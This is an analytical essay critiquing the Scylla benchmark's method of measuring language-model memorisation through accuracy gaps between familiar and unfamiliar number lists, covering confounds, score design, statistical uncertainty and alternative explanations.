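Scylla's prompt requests many lists at once, so it probably avoids the worst of this collapse. But Jang and colleagues' second result means that a model can fit its numbers to a description. Scylla's prompt describes short lists for testing a program, so the model may write numbers that suit that description rather than the ones most common in its training data.

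A tester who uses Scylla's procedure should also fix and report the prompt language and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Both can affect how much a model's answers vary. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), six models all preferred 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, but the spread of their other answers depended on the prompt language and temperature. Prompted in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave only one value at the lowest temperature and six at the highest.

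The assumption seems reasonable as a rough guide, because a model can only learn what test inputs typically look like from its training, and programming tutorials tend to use small numbers. The assumption is much weaker for individual numbers. For example, the OOD pool may include years, which are among the most common four-digit numbers in ordinary text. The 131 numbers from 1900 to 2030 would make up about 1.3% of a pool of 9,900, so a list of ten would have about a 12% chance of containing one.

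A tester could check the assumption by swapping test sets between models. If a model does no better on its own lists than on another model's lists with the same lengths and number range, the procedure has only identified small numbers in general, not anything specific to that model's training.

### A separate test for every model

Because each model writes its own inputs, each takes a different test. Suppose one model tends to write lists of five numbers and another lists of twelve. A five-number list has 10 triples and a twelve-number list has 220, so the same task is much harder for the second model. The OOD lists copy these lengths, so both halves of the second model's test are harder.

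OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest in the study. The two out-of-distribution (OOD) subset-sum problems printed for it have six and seven numbers, with 63 and 127 groups to consider, while the example in Qi and colleagues' description of the task has nine numbers and 511 groups. Two problems are far too few to show that o1-mini had an easier test, but the published results don't rule it out.

Tailoring the inputs to each model affects a single model's ID-OOD gap less, since the ID and OOD problems have matching lengths. Comparisons between models are less reliable, including the finding that larger models have their widest gap at a higher complexity level. A shared test set with fixed lengths and number ranges would fix this. Little would be lost, because all the models mostly wrote numbers below 100. A tester who still wants tailored inputs could give every model both the shared and the tailored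 sets and check whether the models rank in the same order.

### Unfamiliar numbers are also harder

Scylla's OOD numbers are about twice as long as its ID numbers. Whole numbers from 0 to 99 have 1.9 digits on average, and those from 0 to 9,999 have 3.9. Longer numbers take up more tokens, but how many more depends on the model. A model that groups up to three digits into a token uses one token for 85 and two for 4127, while one that splits every digit uses two and four. Qi and colleagues stopped at 9,999 partly to limit this difference, but the cap doesn't remove it.

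Longer numbers also give a model more chances to make arithmetic mistakes. Suppose a model follows a sound procedure for three-sum, adds up 60 triples, and gets each column of digits right 99.9% of the time. With two-digit numbers, it adds 120 columns and makes no mistakes in 89% of problems. Four-digit numbers double the columns to 240 and lower that share to 79%. Accuracy would fall by less than this, because most mistakes don't change the answer. The wrong total for a triple that isn't a solution will rarely equal the target. Still, some of the gap could come from longer sums alone.

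In other tasks, the unfamiliar version may be easier. Qi and colleagues keep the ID lists as the model wrote them but assemble the OOD lists from separate numbers, which loses any structure the original lists had. Their example list for finding the most frequent number is 9, 17, 25, 9, 25, 9, 17, but ten numbers drawn at random from a pool of 9,900 contain a repeat less than 0.5% of the time. Without repeats, every number in the list is equally frequent, and removing duplicates only requires copying the list. Qi and colleagues describe no step that puts the repeats back. If there is none, these two tasks would make the gap look smaller than it should be.

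### Accidental answers

Small numbers also tend to give a problem extra correct answers, as with subset sum earlier, and a tester can calculate how many. Suppose the sampler draws ten numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, and sets the target to the sum of three of them. The list has 120 triples, so 119 others could also reach the target. The chance that a given triple does so depends on how many numbers it shares with the three used to set the target.

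| Numbers shared with the planted triple | Triples | Chance of the same sum | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 | 1 in 100 | 0.21 |
| One | 63 | about 1 in 150 | 0.42 |
| None | 35 | about 1 in 182 | 0.19 |

If two triples share two numbers, their sums match only if the remaining numbers are equal, a 1 in 100 chance. If they share one number or none, the numbers they don't share must have the same sum. Each problem has 0.82 extra correct triples on average. For numbers from 0 to 9,999, each of these chances is about a hundred times smaller, and the average falls to 0.008.

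The 0.82 figure slightly overstates the advantage. A triple that shares two numbers with the planted one can match it only when the list contains the same number twice, and then the model would write the same answer either way. Without those triples, the averages are 0.61 and 0.006.

The same calculation for other tasks shows that the advantage grows with complexity. The subset-sum row assumes that the planted answer has five numbers.

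| Task, with ten numbers | Possible groups | Extra answers, 0 to 99 | Extra answers, 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sum | 45 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| Three-sum | 120 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| Four-sum | 210 | 1.35 | 0.014 |
| Subset sum | 1,023 | 3.9 | 0.04 |

Because of this, even a solver that has memorised nothing could be more accurate on familiar problems. For example, a solver that tries 40 different groups at random, and gives a correct one if it finds any, solves about half of the familiar three-sum problems and a third of the unfamiliar ones. If accidental answers occur independently of each other, the gap between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems is about 3 percentage points on two-sum, 16 on three-sum, 18 on four-sum and 14 on subset sum. For a solver that tries 100 groups, the gaps are about 0, 8, 25 and 28 points.

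So the weaker solver's gap first widens and then narrows as the tasks get harder, and the stronger solver's gap is widest on a harder task. Qi and colleagues report these same two main patterns in language models and explain them by memorisation. A random solver is a crude stand-in for a language model, and this calculation doesn't prove their explanation wrong. But a tester has to account for accidental answers before reading either pattern as a sign of memorisation.

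Real familiar lists may have even more correct answers than random ones, because their numbers can follow a pattern. When numbers are evenly spaced, different groups add up to the same sum far more often. In Qi and colleagues' example for subset sum within a range, the numbers go from 3 to 51 in steps of four, and seventeen different groups have a sum in the required range of 52 to 56.

Accidental answers help a model only if the verifier accepts them. Qi and colleagues don't say whether theirs does, and the introduction to the test's code repository, *SCYLLA* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024), doesn't describe the marking. Judging by the published scores, though, the verifier almost certainly accepts any correct answer, at least for the three-sum task in which any multiple of ten will do. A model's generalisation score can't exceed its OOD accuracy, and o1-mini scored 0.979 on the three kinds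 of three-sum. If the three tasks count equally, it must have solved at least 94% of the OOD problems in the multiple-of-ten task. Those problems usually have several correct triples, so a verifier that accepted only one stored answer could hardly have produced that score, unless it happened to search for triples in the same order as the model.

A verifier that accepted only the planted answer would instead make the gap too small. A model that stopped at the first correct triple would often name a different one and be marked wrong, mostly on the familiar lists.

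### Controls

Scylla's multiple-of-ten tasks already provide a partial control, because only last digits matter in them. Last digits are spread evenly in both number ranges, so a random list of ten numbers from either range has about 12 qualifying triples out of 120 and about 21 qualifying quadruples out of 210. If the gap is as wide on these tasks as on those with an exact target, accidental answers are unlikely to be its main cause.

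Qi and colleagues' main results average the three kinds of three-sum, so a reader cannot make this comparison from them. A replication should report the tasks separately. It should also count the correct answers in the familiar lists, because the last digits in lists that models write may not be evenly spread. In the printed example for subset sum, five of the six numbers end in 8. This control also does not rule out an effect of the numbers' length, since a model may add them in full before looking at the last digit.

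A tester can make an unfamiliar version of a task with the same number of correct answers by multiplying every number by the same constant. Take the list 12, 47, 85, 31, 68, 54, 90, 23 with the target 122. Multiplying by 37 gives the list 444, 1739, 3145, 1147, 2516, 1998, 3330, 851 and the target 4,514. The answer changes from 31, 68 and 23 to 1147, 2516 and 851. Two groups of numbers have equal sums after the multiplication exactly when they did before, so the number of correct answers stays the same. Multiplying also preserves order, repeats and shortest routes, and it preserves which numbers are multiples of ten because 37 has no factor in common with 10. It therefore works for all 17 of Scylla's anchor tasks, provided the tester also multiplies the limits in the tasks with a target range. If accuracy still falls on the multiplied lists, the cause must be the size or the unfamiliarity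 of the numbers.

Alternatively, the tester could count the correct answers to each generated problem by brute force and keep only problems with exactly one. This takes little compute for short lists, but with two-digit numbers it would reject about half of the three-sum problems and nearly all of the subset-sum problems. It would also introduce a bias, because mid-sized targets have the most accidental answers. The surviving familiar problems would tend to have unusually small or large targets, which a model can often reach by starting with the smallest or largest numbers in the list. Nearly all the unfamiliar problems would survive, so their targets would stay ordinary. A tester who uses this filter should match the familiar and unfamiliar problems on how extreme their targets are.

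The tester can remove the difference in how the ID and OOD lists are put together. For the ID lists, the sampler draws distinct numbers from those the model wrote and arranges them at random, just as it does with the OOD numbers. For tasks that need repeats, it adds the same number of repeats to both kinds of list. Running the model's original ID lists as a third condition would then show how much the model gains from familiar patterns in a list, beyond what it gains from familiar numbers.

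To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of size, a tester needs unfamiliar numbers that are no larger than the familiar ones. Scylla's ranges contain very few, because the models write most of the numbers below 100 themselves. The tester could instead prompt the model for lists of four-digit numbers and compare those it writes often with those it never writes. Both groups need a similar share of round numbers, since 2000 + 3000 is easier than 2748 + 3691 whatever a model has seen. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for shortest-path problems, testing generalisation to unseen maps separately from generalisation to longer problems.

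The tester should also measure arithmetic separately, by giving the model three numbers from each range and asking only for their sum. If the model adds four-digit numbers almost perfectly, addition errors cannot explain a 30-point gap on three-sum. If it often gets these sums wrong, the tester should expect a gap even from a model with a fully general procedure.

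## Scoring the gap and measuring its uncertainty

Once the verifier has marked the answers, the tester has two accuracies for each task. Let A_ID be the share of familiar (ID) problems that the model solved, and A_OOD the share of unfamiliar (OOD) ones. Qi and colleagues define the gap between them as

gap = max(0, A_ID − A_OOD).

The maximum clips the gap at zero, so a model that does better on unfamiliar problems has a gap of zero, not a negative one. The generalisation score subtracts this gap from OOD accuracy:

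S = A_OOD − max(0, A_ID − A_OOD).

Critical complexity is the level at which the gap is largest. Here are the calculations for an invented model:

| Level | A_ID | A_OOD | Clipped gap | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| N to N² | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| N² to N³ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| N³ to N⁴ | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 2^N | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

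The gap widens to 0.30 and then narrows, a pattern Qi and colleagues call a generalisation valley. This model's critical complexity is N² to N³, although its S is lowest at the next level up.

When the gap is positive, S simplifies to 2A_OOD − A_ID, so a negative S means the model's accuracy on familiar problems is more than double its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, as with the accuracies of 0.30 and 0.14 in the table.

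### A better model can get a lower score

Suppose one model solves 90% of familiar problems and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while another solves 30% of both. The first gets an S of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the second gets 0.3, even though the first solves more problems of both kinds, including the unfamiliar ones that are supposed to measure generalisation. The first model could raise its S to 0.5 by getting worse at familiar problems until it solved only half of them.

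Qi and colleagues reasonably want to reward accuracy on unfamiliar problems and penalise reliance on memorisation, but they do not explain why they weight the two equally. If the penalty were less than half the gap, the first model would rank higher.

Very different results can also give the same S. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0, and so does one that solves every familiar problem and half of the unfamiliar ones. From S alone, a reader can work out that OOD accuracy is between S and (1 + S)/2, and that the gap is at most (1 − S)/2. If S is negative, the gap is also at least |S|.

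### What Scylla found in October 2024

Qi and colleagues tested 28 models, prompting each to think step by step. They report that the gap typically follows the valley pattern and that its peak moves to harder tasks as models get larger. They list S and the critical complexity for every model, and the table below gives a selection. The number at the end of most model names is the size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

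| Model | N | N to N² | N² to N³ | N³ to N⁴ | 2^N | Critical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.547 | 0.226 | 0.042 | −0.009 | 0.018 | N |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.631 | 0.173 | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.007 | N |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.887 | 0.268 | 0.152 | 0.063 | 0.056 | N to N² |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.849 | 0.568 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.037 | N to N² |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.969 | 0.521 | 0.137 | 0.102 | 0.045 | N to N² |
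| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.115 | −0.027 | 0.010 | N³ to N⁴ |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.129 | 0.044 | 0.010 | N³ to N⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.934 | 0.810 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.079 | N² to N³ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.514 | 0.122 | 0.136 | N³ to N⁴ |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.900 | 0.882 | −0.109 | −0.218 | −0.050 | N³ to N⁴ |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.847 | 0.516 | 0.262 | N³ to N⁴ |
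| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.457 | 0.238 | N³ to N⁴ |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.517 | −0.008 | 2^N |
| o1-mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.680 | 2^N |

The best evidence for the shift comes from the seven Qwen1.5 models, whose critical complexity (the level where the gap is widest) never falls as size increases. Their seven results could come in 210 distinct orders, and only one of those never falls, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Llama-3.1 family, critical complexity rises one level from 8B to 70B and another from 70B to 405B. Size predicts it much less well across families. For example, Gemma-2-2B has a critical complexity one level above that of Qwen1.5-32B.

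The evidence for the valley is weaker than a list of 28 critical complexities suggests. Any five gaps have a largest one unless they tie, so a model can have a critical complexity without having a valley. The largest gap is at the easiest level for the two smallest Qwen1.5 models and at the hardest level for GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, so these four models show at most half a valley. A valley could also arise simply because the gap has little room to grow when accuracy is near 100% or near zero. The next section examines this explanation.

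GPT-4o-mini is the exception to the size pattern that Qi and colleagues discuss, with a higher critical complexity than GPT-4o. They suggest that it may have had better training, on data based on GPT-4o. They also take a critical complexity of 2^N as a sign that a model can handle highly complex tasks. But GPT-4o-mini scored −0.008 at 2^N, against 0.238 for GPT-4o, so its high critical complexity seems to reflect trouble on the hardest tasks more than strength.

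GPT-4o must have solved at least 24% of the unfamiliar problems at the 2^N level, which is beyond its critical complexity. Critical complexity is therefore not the "upper bound" on generalisation that Qi and colleagues describe in their abstract.

Ten of the 28 models have an S within 0.1 of zero at their own critical complexity. Their ID accuracy there is roughly double their OOD accuracy, but S is the same for accuracies of 90% and 45% as for 20% and 10%. For Qwen1.5-110B, an S of 0.044 is consistent with any gap up to 0.478.

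The flaw in S also affects the rankings. Ten models have a negative score at the N³ to N⁴ level, so a model that got every answer wrong would rank above them. Llama-3-70B scored −0.218 there, which means it solved at least 21.8% of the familiar problems. Qwen1.5-1.8B, about a fortieth of its size, has a higher S at each of the three hardest levels.

Qwen2.5-7B's results are harder to explain. Qi and colleagues call it the top performer among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but its score of 0.617 on the easiest level is the lowest of the ten models in that range and well below the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's 0.934. It must have failed at least 19% of the unfamiliar problems that asked for a minimum, maximum or mode, yet it did comparatively well on three-sum. The format of its answers could be the cause, and checking the raw answers would show whether it is.

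This oddity also affects one of their conclusions, that specialising Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics or code helps mainly on the easier levels. The specialised versions scored 0.971 and 0.969 on the easiest level, far above the original 7B model's 0.617 but only slightly above the 3B model's 0.934.

Qi and colleagues also describe the ID accuracy of the three largest Qwen1.5 models as nearly perfect, but for Qwen1.5-32B that can't be true at every level. Its gap is largest at N to N², where an S of 0.521 means the gap is at most 0.24. The gap at N² to N³ can't be larger than that, so with an S of 0.137 there, the model's ID accuracy is at most 62%.

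No published study appears to have rerun Scylla on models from 2025 or 2026, and the code that Qi and colleagues released contains only the original test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) is the closest recent study. It compares play in positions that differ in how much relevant material a model is likely to have seen. Without extra reasoning, performance fell to random levels when relevant material was sparse. This result supports the general approach of comparing familiar with unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't test the valley in Scylla's tasks.

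The models in the table are therefore at least two years old. Because o1-mini already scored 0.949 on the four-sum tasks, a rerun on current models would probably need longer lists or harder tasks to find a measurable gap.

### Chance variation on one task

Each accuracy comes from 256 problems, and another 256 from the same generator would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the accuracy typically varies between such samples. For answers marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of problems. If a model solves half of 256 problems, the standard error is √(0.25/256), or about 0.031.

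The ID and OOD problems are separate samples, so the variance (squared standard error) of the unclipped gap is the sum of the variances of the two accuracies. The gap's standard error is therefore √2 × 0.031 = 0.044. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 8.7 percentage points. If this model shows a gap of 8 percentage points on one task, the tester can't rule out that the true gap is zero.

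S is noisier because it counts OOD accuracy twice when the gap is positive. Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the standard error is √(4 + 1) × 0.031 = 0.070 and the interval extends 0.137 either way. Two models with similar accuracies would have to differ by about 0.19 in S for a tester to be confident that the difference is real.

Averaging over three tasks divides these margins by √3, to 0.050 for the gap and 0.079 for S. Two models' S scores would then have to differ by about 0.11 for us to tell which model did better. On the four-sum tasks, Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.516 and GPT-4o scored 0.457, so they are too close to rank.

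The formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the standard error is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which allows for errors that did not show up in the test. For a model that solves 256 out of 256 problems, the Wilson interval runs from 98.5% to 100%, and o1-mini's perfect score on the easiest tasks should be read this way.

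### Clipping creates a gap out of nothing

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on both kinds of problem. Its measured gap will be positive about as often as it is negative, and over many runs these errors cancel. Clipping replaces the negative gaps with zeros and keeps the positive ones, so the average rises above zero. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average after clipping is the standard error divided by √(2π), which here is 0.044/2.507, or about 0.018. The model will therefore appear to have a gap of nearly 2 percentage points on average, and its S will be too low by the same amount.

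The size of this bias at each level depends on whether the tester clips before or after averaging across tasks, which the formula doesn't specify. Averaging the accuracies of three tasks before clipping reduces the bias to about 0.010, while clipping each task first leaves it at 0.018 however many tasks there are. The order can also change the result when there is no sampling error. For example, if a model has ID and OOD accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4 on one task and 0.4 and 0.8 on another, averaging first gives an S of 0.6, while clipping first gives 0.4.

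### Finding the peak

Critical complexity is less stable than the gaps it comes from, because a small change in one gap can move the peak to another level. Suppose the true gaps at two neighbouring levels are 0.15 and 0.12. Estimating the 0.03 difference between them requires four measured accuracies. If each is near 50% and comes from 256 problems, the standard error of the difference is 0.0625, and the wrong level will have the larger measured gap in about 32% of runs. With three tasks per level, this falls to about 20%. To get the order right 95% of the time, the tester would need about 3,000 problems of each kind at each level.

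Picking the largest gap also exaggerates its size. A model with 50% accuracy on everything and no true gap at any level would still have a critical complexity, which would be equally likely to fall at any of the five levels. With one task per level, its largest measured gap would average about 0.05. A tester can avoid this exaggeration by using one batch of problems to find the peak and a fresh batch to measure the gap there.

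Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions but allows it for more complicated statistics, and the position of a peak is one of these. To bootstrap it, the tester randomly resamples the original results for each set of problems, allowing repeats, then recomputes the five gaps and records which is largest. After several thousand rounds, the tester can report how often the peak fell at each level, for example N² to N³ in 61% of rounds and N³ to N⁴ in 34%, which is much more informative than naming a single level.

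These percentages can be misleading when two levels have almost the same true gap. *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method, valid even with ties, for finding a set of candidates for the smallest of several averages at a stated level of confidence. Reversing the sign of the gaps gives candidates for the largest instead. A tester could then report that the critical complexity is one of two or three levels.

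### More problems or more tasks?

All these margins assume that the tester cares only about the particular tasks in the test. *New Report*, which summarises the February 2026 guidance on evaluating AI systems from NIST, the US standards agency, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) and generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). NIST asks evaluators to state which they are measuring, because the appropriate intervals differ.

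For a single task, the wider population can be every problem the generator could produce, and 256 random problems represent it fairly well. But a claim about "tasks of N³ to N⁴ complexity" is about a population of tasks, and Scylla has only three at that level, all versions of four-sum.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this can matter on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different details. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

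The choice of tasks should affect the gap less than it affects raw accuracy, because a hard task lowers both ID and OOD accuracy and some of this effect cancels. But the gap can still differ between tasks. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the tasks that could belong to a level. Choosing three tasks then contributes 0.10/√3, or 0.058, to the standard error, while sampling 256 problems of each kind per task contributes 0.026. The combined margin is about 0.12 either way. With unlimited problems, the margin would still be 0.11, so adding tasks would help much more than adding problems.

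Bootstrapping over the three tasks won't fix this, because three tasks give very little information about how tasks vary. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. In a similar experiment on programming tasks from only two code repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. Qiu instead estimates the variation from earlier results on other models. In the programming experiment, results from 10 systems predicted the typical variation for 119 others to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Results from Scylla's 28 models could be used in the same way if they were public for each task, although Qiu tested the method on accuracies, not gaps.

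### New seeds, not just new answers

Testers often repeat a run to see how much the score changes, but repeating it on the same problems shows only prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A tester with a generator can capture both by using a new random seed to generate the problems for each run.

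A limited budget is also better spent on new problems than on repeated answers to the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, while using the same budget to ask four times as many questions cuts it to a quarter. Lowering the model's temperature makes its answers more repeatable but doesn't necessarily reduce the variance of the score. In another of Miller's examples, it removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variation between questions, leaving the total unchanged.

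When comparing two models, the tester can give both the same problems and analyse the difference on each one. This reduces the noise from problems that are hard for both models. Wang estimates that, on a 164-question programming test, pairing results this way and averaging over repeated answers reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Scylla's results can't be paired because each model gets its own problems, which is another reason to add a shared test set.

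Pairing can also make the estimate of the ID-OOD gap more precise. If the tester makes each unfamiliar problem by multiplying a familiar one by 37, as in the control described earlier, the two form a pair. At 50% accuracy and with a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results, the margin of error on the gap falls from 0.087 to 0.061.

### What to report

A report should give both raw accuracies for every task, along with the number of problems and an interval for each. Readers can calculate the gap and S from these, but they can't recover the accuracies from S. For a model that solved 179 of 256 familiar problems and 102 of 256 unfamiliar ones, the entry would be:

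| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| OOD accuracy | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Unclipped gap | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| S | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |

The gap here is clearly above zero, but S could be positive or negative, so reporting only S would leave out the clearest result in the table.

The gap should not be clipped at zero. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning, leaves it unclipped and defines it as in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. Negative gaps show how much of the variation is noise and may reveal tasks whose unfamiliar version is easier. The tester should publish results from several generator seeds, with the problems and the marked answers, so that others can check oddities like Qwen2.5-7B's score. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can calculate paired, clustered and bootstrap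 confidence intervals from such data.

For each level, researchers should report the gap on every task before the average, and state whether the average's uncertainty interval applies only to those tasks or to a wider population of tasks. They should report critical complexity as a set of plausible levels or as bootstrap percentages for each level. If the gaps at all five levels are compatible with a flat line, they should report that the test found no peak.

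## Whether a gap means memorisation

Qi and colleagues treat the gap between ID and OOD accuracy as an estimate of how much a model relies on memorisation. Their reasoning amounts to a subtraction. A model can solve a familiar problem through a general procedure or through memorised patterns, but only the procedure works on an unfamiliar one. If the procedure solves a share g of the problems in each set, and memorised patterns solve a further share m of the familiar ones, then

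A_ID = g + m

A_OOD = g

and the gap equals m. The argument is persuasive because so little differs between the two sets. The task, the wording and the lengths of the lists are the same, and a sound procedure for three-sum works as well for 4127 as for 41. If accuracy falls when only the numbers change, some of the model's success must have depended on the numbers.

The argument also narrows what the model could have memorised to facts about particular numbers and habits tied to common numbers. Recall of whole problems is very unlikely, and a memorised solution template would help equally with both sets.

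Its weak point is the assumption that g is the same in both sets. A general procedure may fail more often on unfamiliar numbers, and the gap would then include those failures.

### Evidence that familiarity matters

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with public training data. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number appeared in the training data. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the products right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of first numbers than on the least frequent tenth. On addition, where it got 88% right, the difference was 17 points.

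All the first numbers were below 100, so the difference can't come from comparing two-digit with four-digit numbers. But Razeghi and colleagues rightly make no causal claim, because the most frequent numbers below 100 probably include most single digits and round numbers such as 10 and 20, which are easier to multiply by regardless of what a model has seen. Their comparison of 24 with 23 is fairer and still shows a difference of more than 20 points, but it is only one pair.

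Comparing a common task with a rare one of similar difficulty avoids most of this problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The likelihood of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the steps are the same.

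Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured the effects of difficulty and frequency together using shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. A shift of 13 should be the hardest to decode, because larger shifts can be decoded in fewer steps by going round the alphabet the other way. It is also by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered for the largest shifts. In a statistical model of the results, the number of steps and the frequency of the shift both had significant effects.

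Some of the jump at 13 may have another cause. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters in the wrong direction. At 13 this mistake doesn't change the answer, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter.

Prabhakar and colleagues' better evidence comes from answers that disagreed with the model's working. On nonsense words, GPT-4 made a mistake in its letter-by-letter working in 84 of 100 problems with a shift of 13 and in 79 of 100 with a shift of 4. It still gave the right final answer in 19 of those 84, but in only one of the 79. They suggest that for the more common shift, 13, the model has a second, memorised route from the coded word to the answer. It can hardly have memorised the nonsense words, so it has probably memorised which letter stands for which under that shift, which would help it decode any word but only at that shift.

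Frequency in the training data can also improve a model's performance without any recall. Wang and colleagues found that the Pythia models translated better into languages for which the training data contained more of the relevant phrase pairs. Yet their measure of memorisation was not significant for translation, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training data. They suggest that more relevant data can make a model generalise better. Similarly, a model may apply one procedure to both 47 and 4127, but less reliably to 4127 because it saw fewer such numbers in training.

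### The same pattern from difficulty alone

The rival explanation for the gap is that unfamiliar problems are harder, because of their longer numbers and fewer accidental answers.

Long numbers cause mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except one that could run code. Most models already made mistakes at 20 digits. Familiarity can't explain much of the decline beyond 20 digits, because a random 20-digit number is as new to a model as a random 40-digit one. Many of the mistakes were wrong carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10. These mistakes were largely independent, so the chance of avoiding them all in n such columns was roughly (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a mistake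 in one column.

A constant difference in difficulty is enough to reproduce both of Scylla's main findings. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracies of 12%, 50% and 88% correspond to log-odds of about −2, 0 and 2. Exam designers often use this scale because it lets them model a candidate's log-odds on a question as ability minus difficulty.

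Suppose a model's log-odds on familiar problems are 4, 2, 0.75, −1 and −3 at the five complexity levels, and unfamiliar numbers lower them by 1.5 at each level. A stronger model's log-odds are 2 higher at every level, with the same 1.5 penalty.

| Level | A_ID | A_OOD | Gap | A_ID, stronger model | A_OOD, stronger model | Gap, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
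| N to N² | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| N² to N³ | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| N³ to N⁴ | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 2^N | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The first model's gap widens to 0.36 and then narrows, forming a generalisation valley. The stronger model's gap peaks one level higher, the same shift that Qi and colleagues found in larger models. Neither result involves memorisation. The same penalty lowers accuracy by a few percentage points when accuracy is near 100% or zero, and by many when it is near 50%. Under this explanation, critical complexity is just the level at which a model gets about half the problems right, and that level is higher for a stronger model.

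Razeghi and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-J-6B to convert decades to years and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Worked examples | Accuracy | Gap between frequent and rare numbers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 14.3 |
| 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0 |

The gap widened and then narrowed as accuracy rose, although the model, its training data and the task stayed the same. The examples may have changed how much the model relied on memorised answers, but the 100% ceiling on accuracy explains the narrowing without that assumption.

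### Telling the explanations apart

A tester can start by converting the accuracies to log-odds. The invented model in the section on scoring had gaps of 12, 30 and 16 percentage points at the three middle levels. In log-odds these gaps are 1.06, 1.25 and 0.97, with standard errors of 0.28, 0.19 and 0.23. They are compatible with a constant penalty, even though they seemed to peak sharply in percentage points. At the hardest level the gap is only 0.25 in log-odds, but that comes from accuracies of 10% and 8%, where a few lucky guesses in each set would be enough to hide a real difference.

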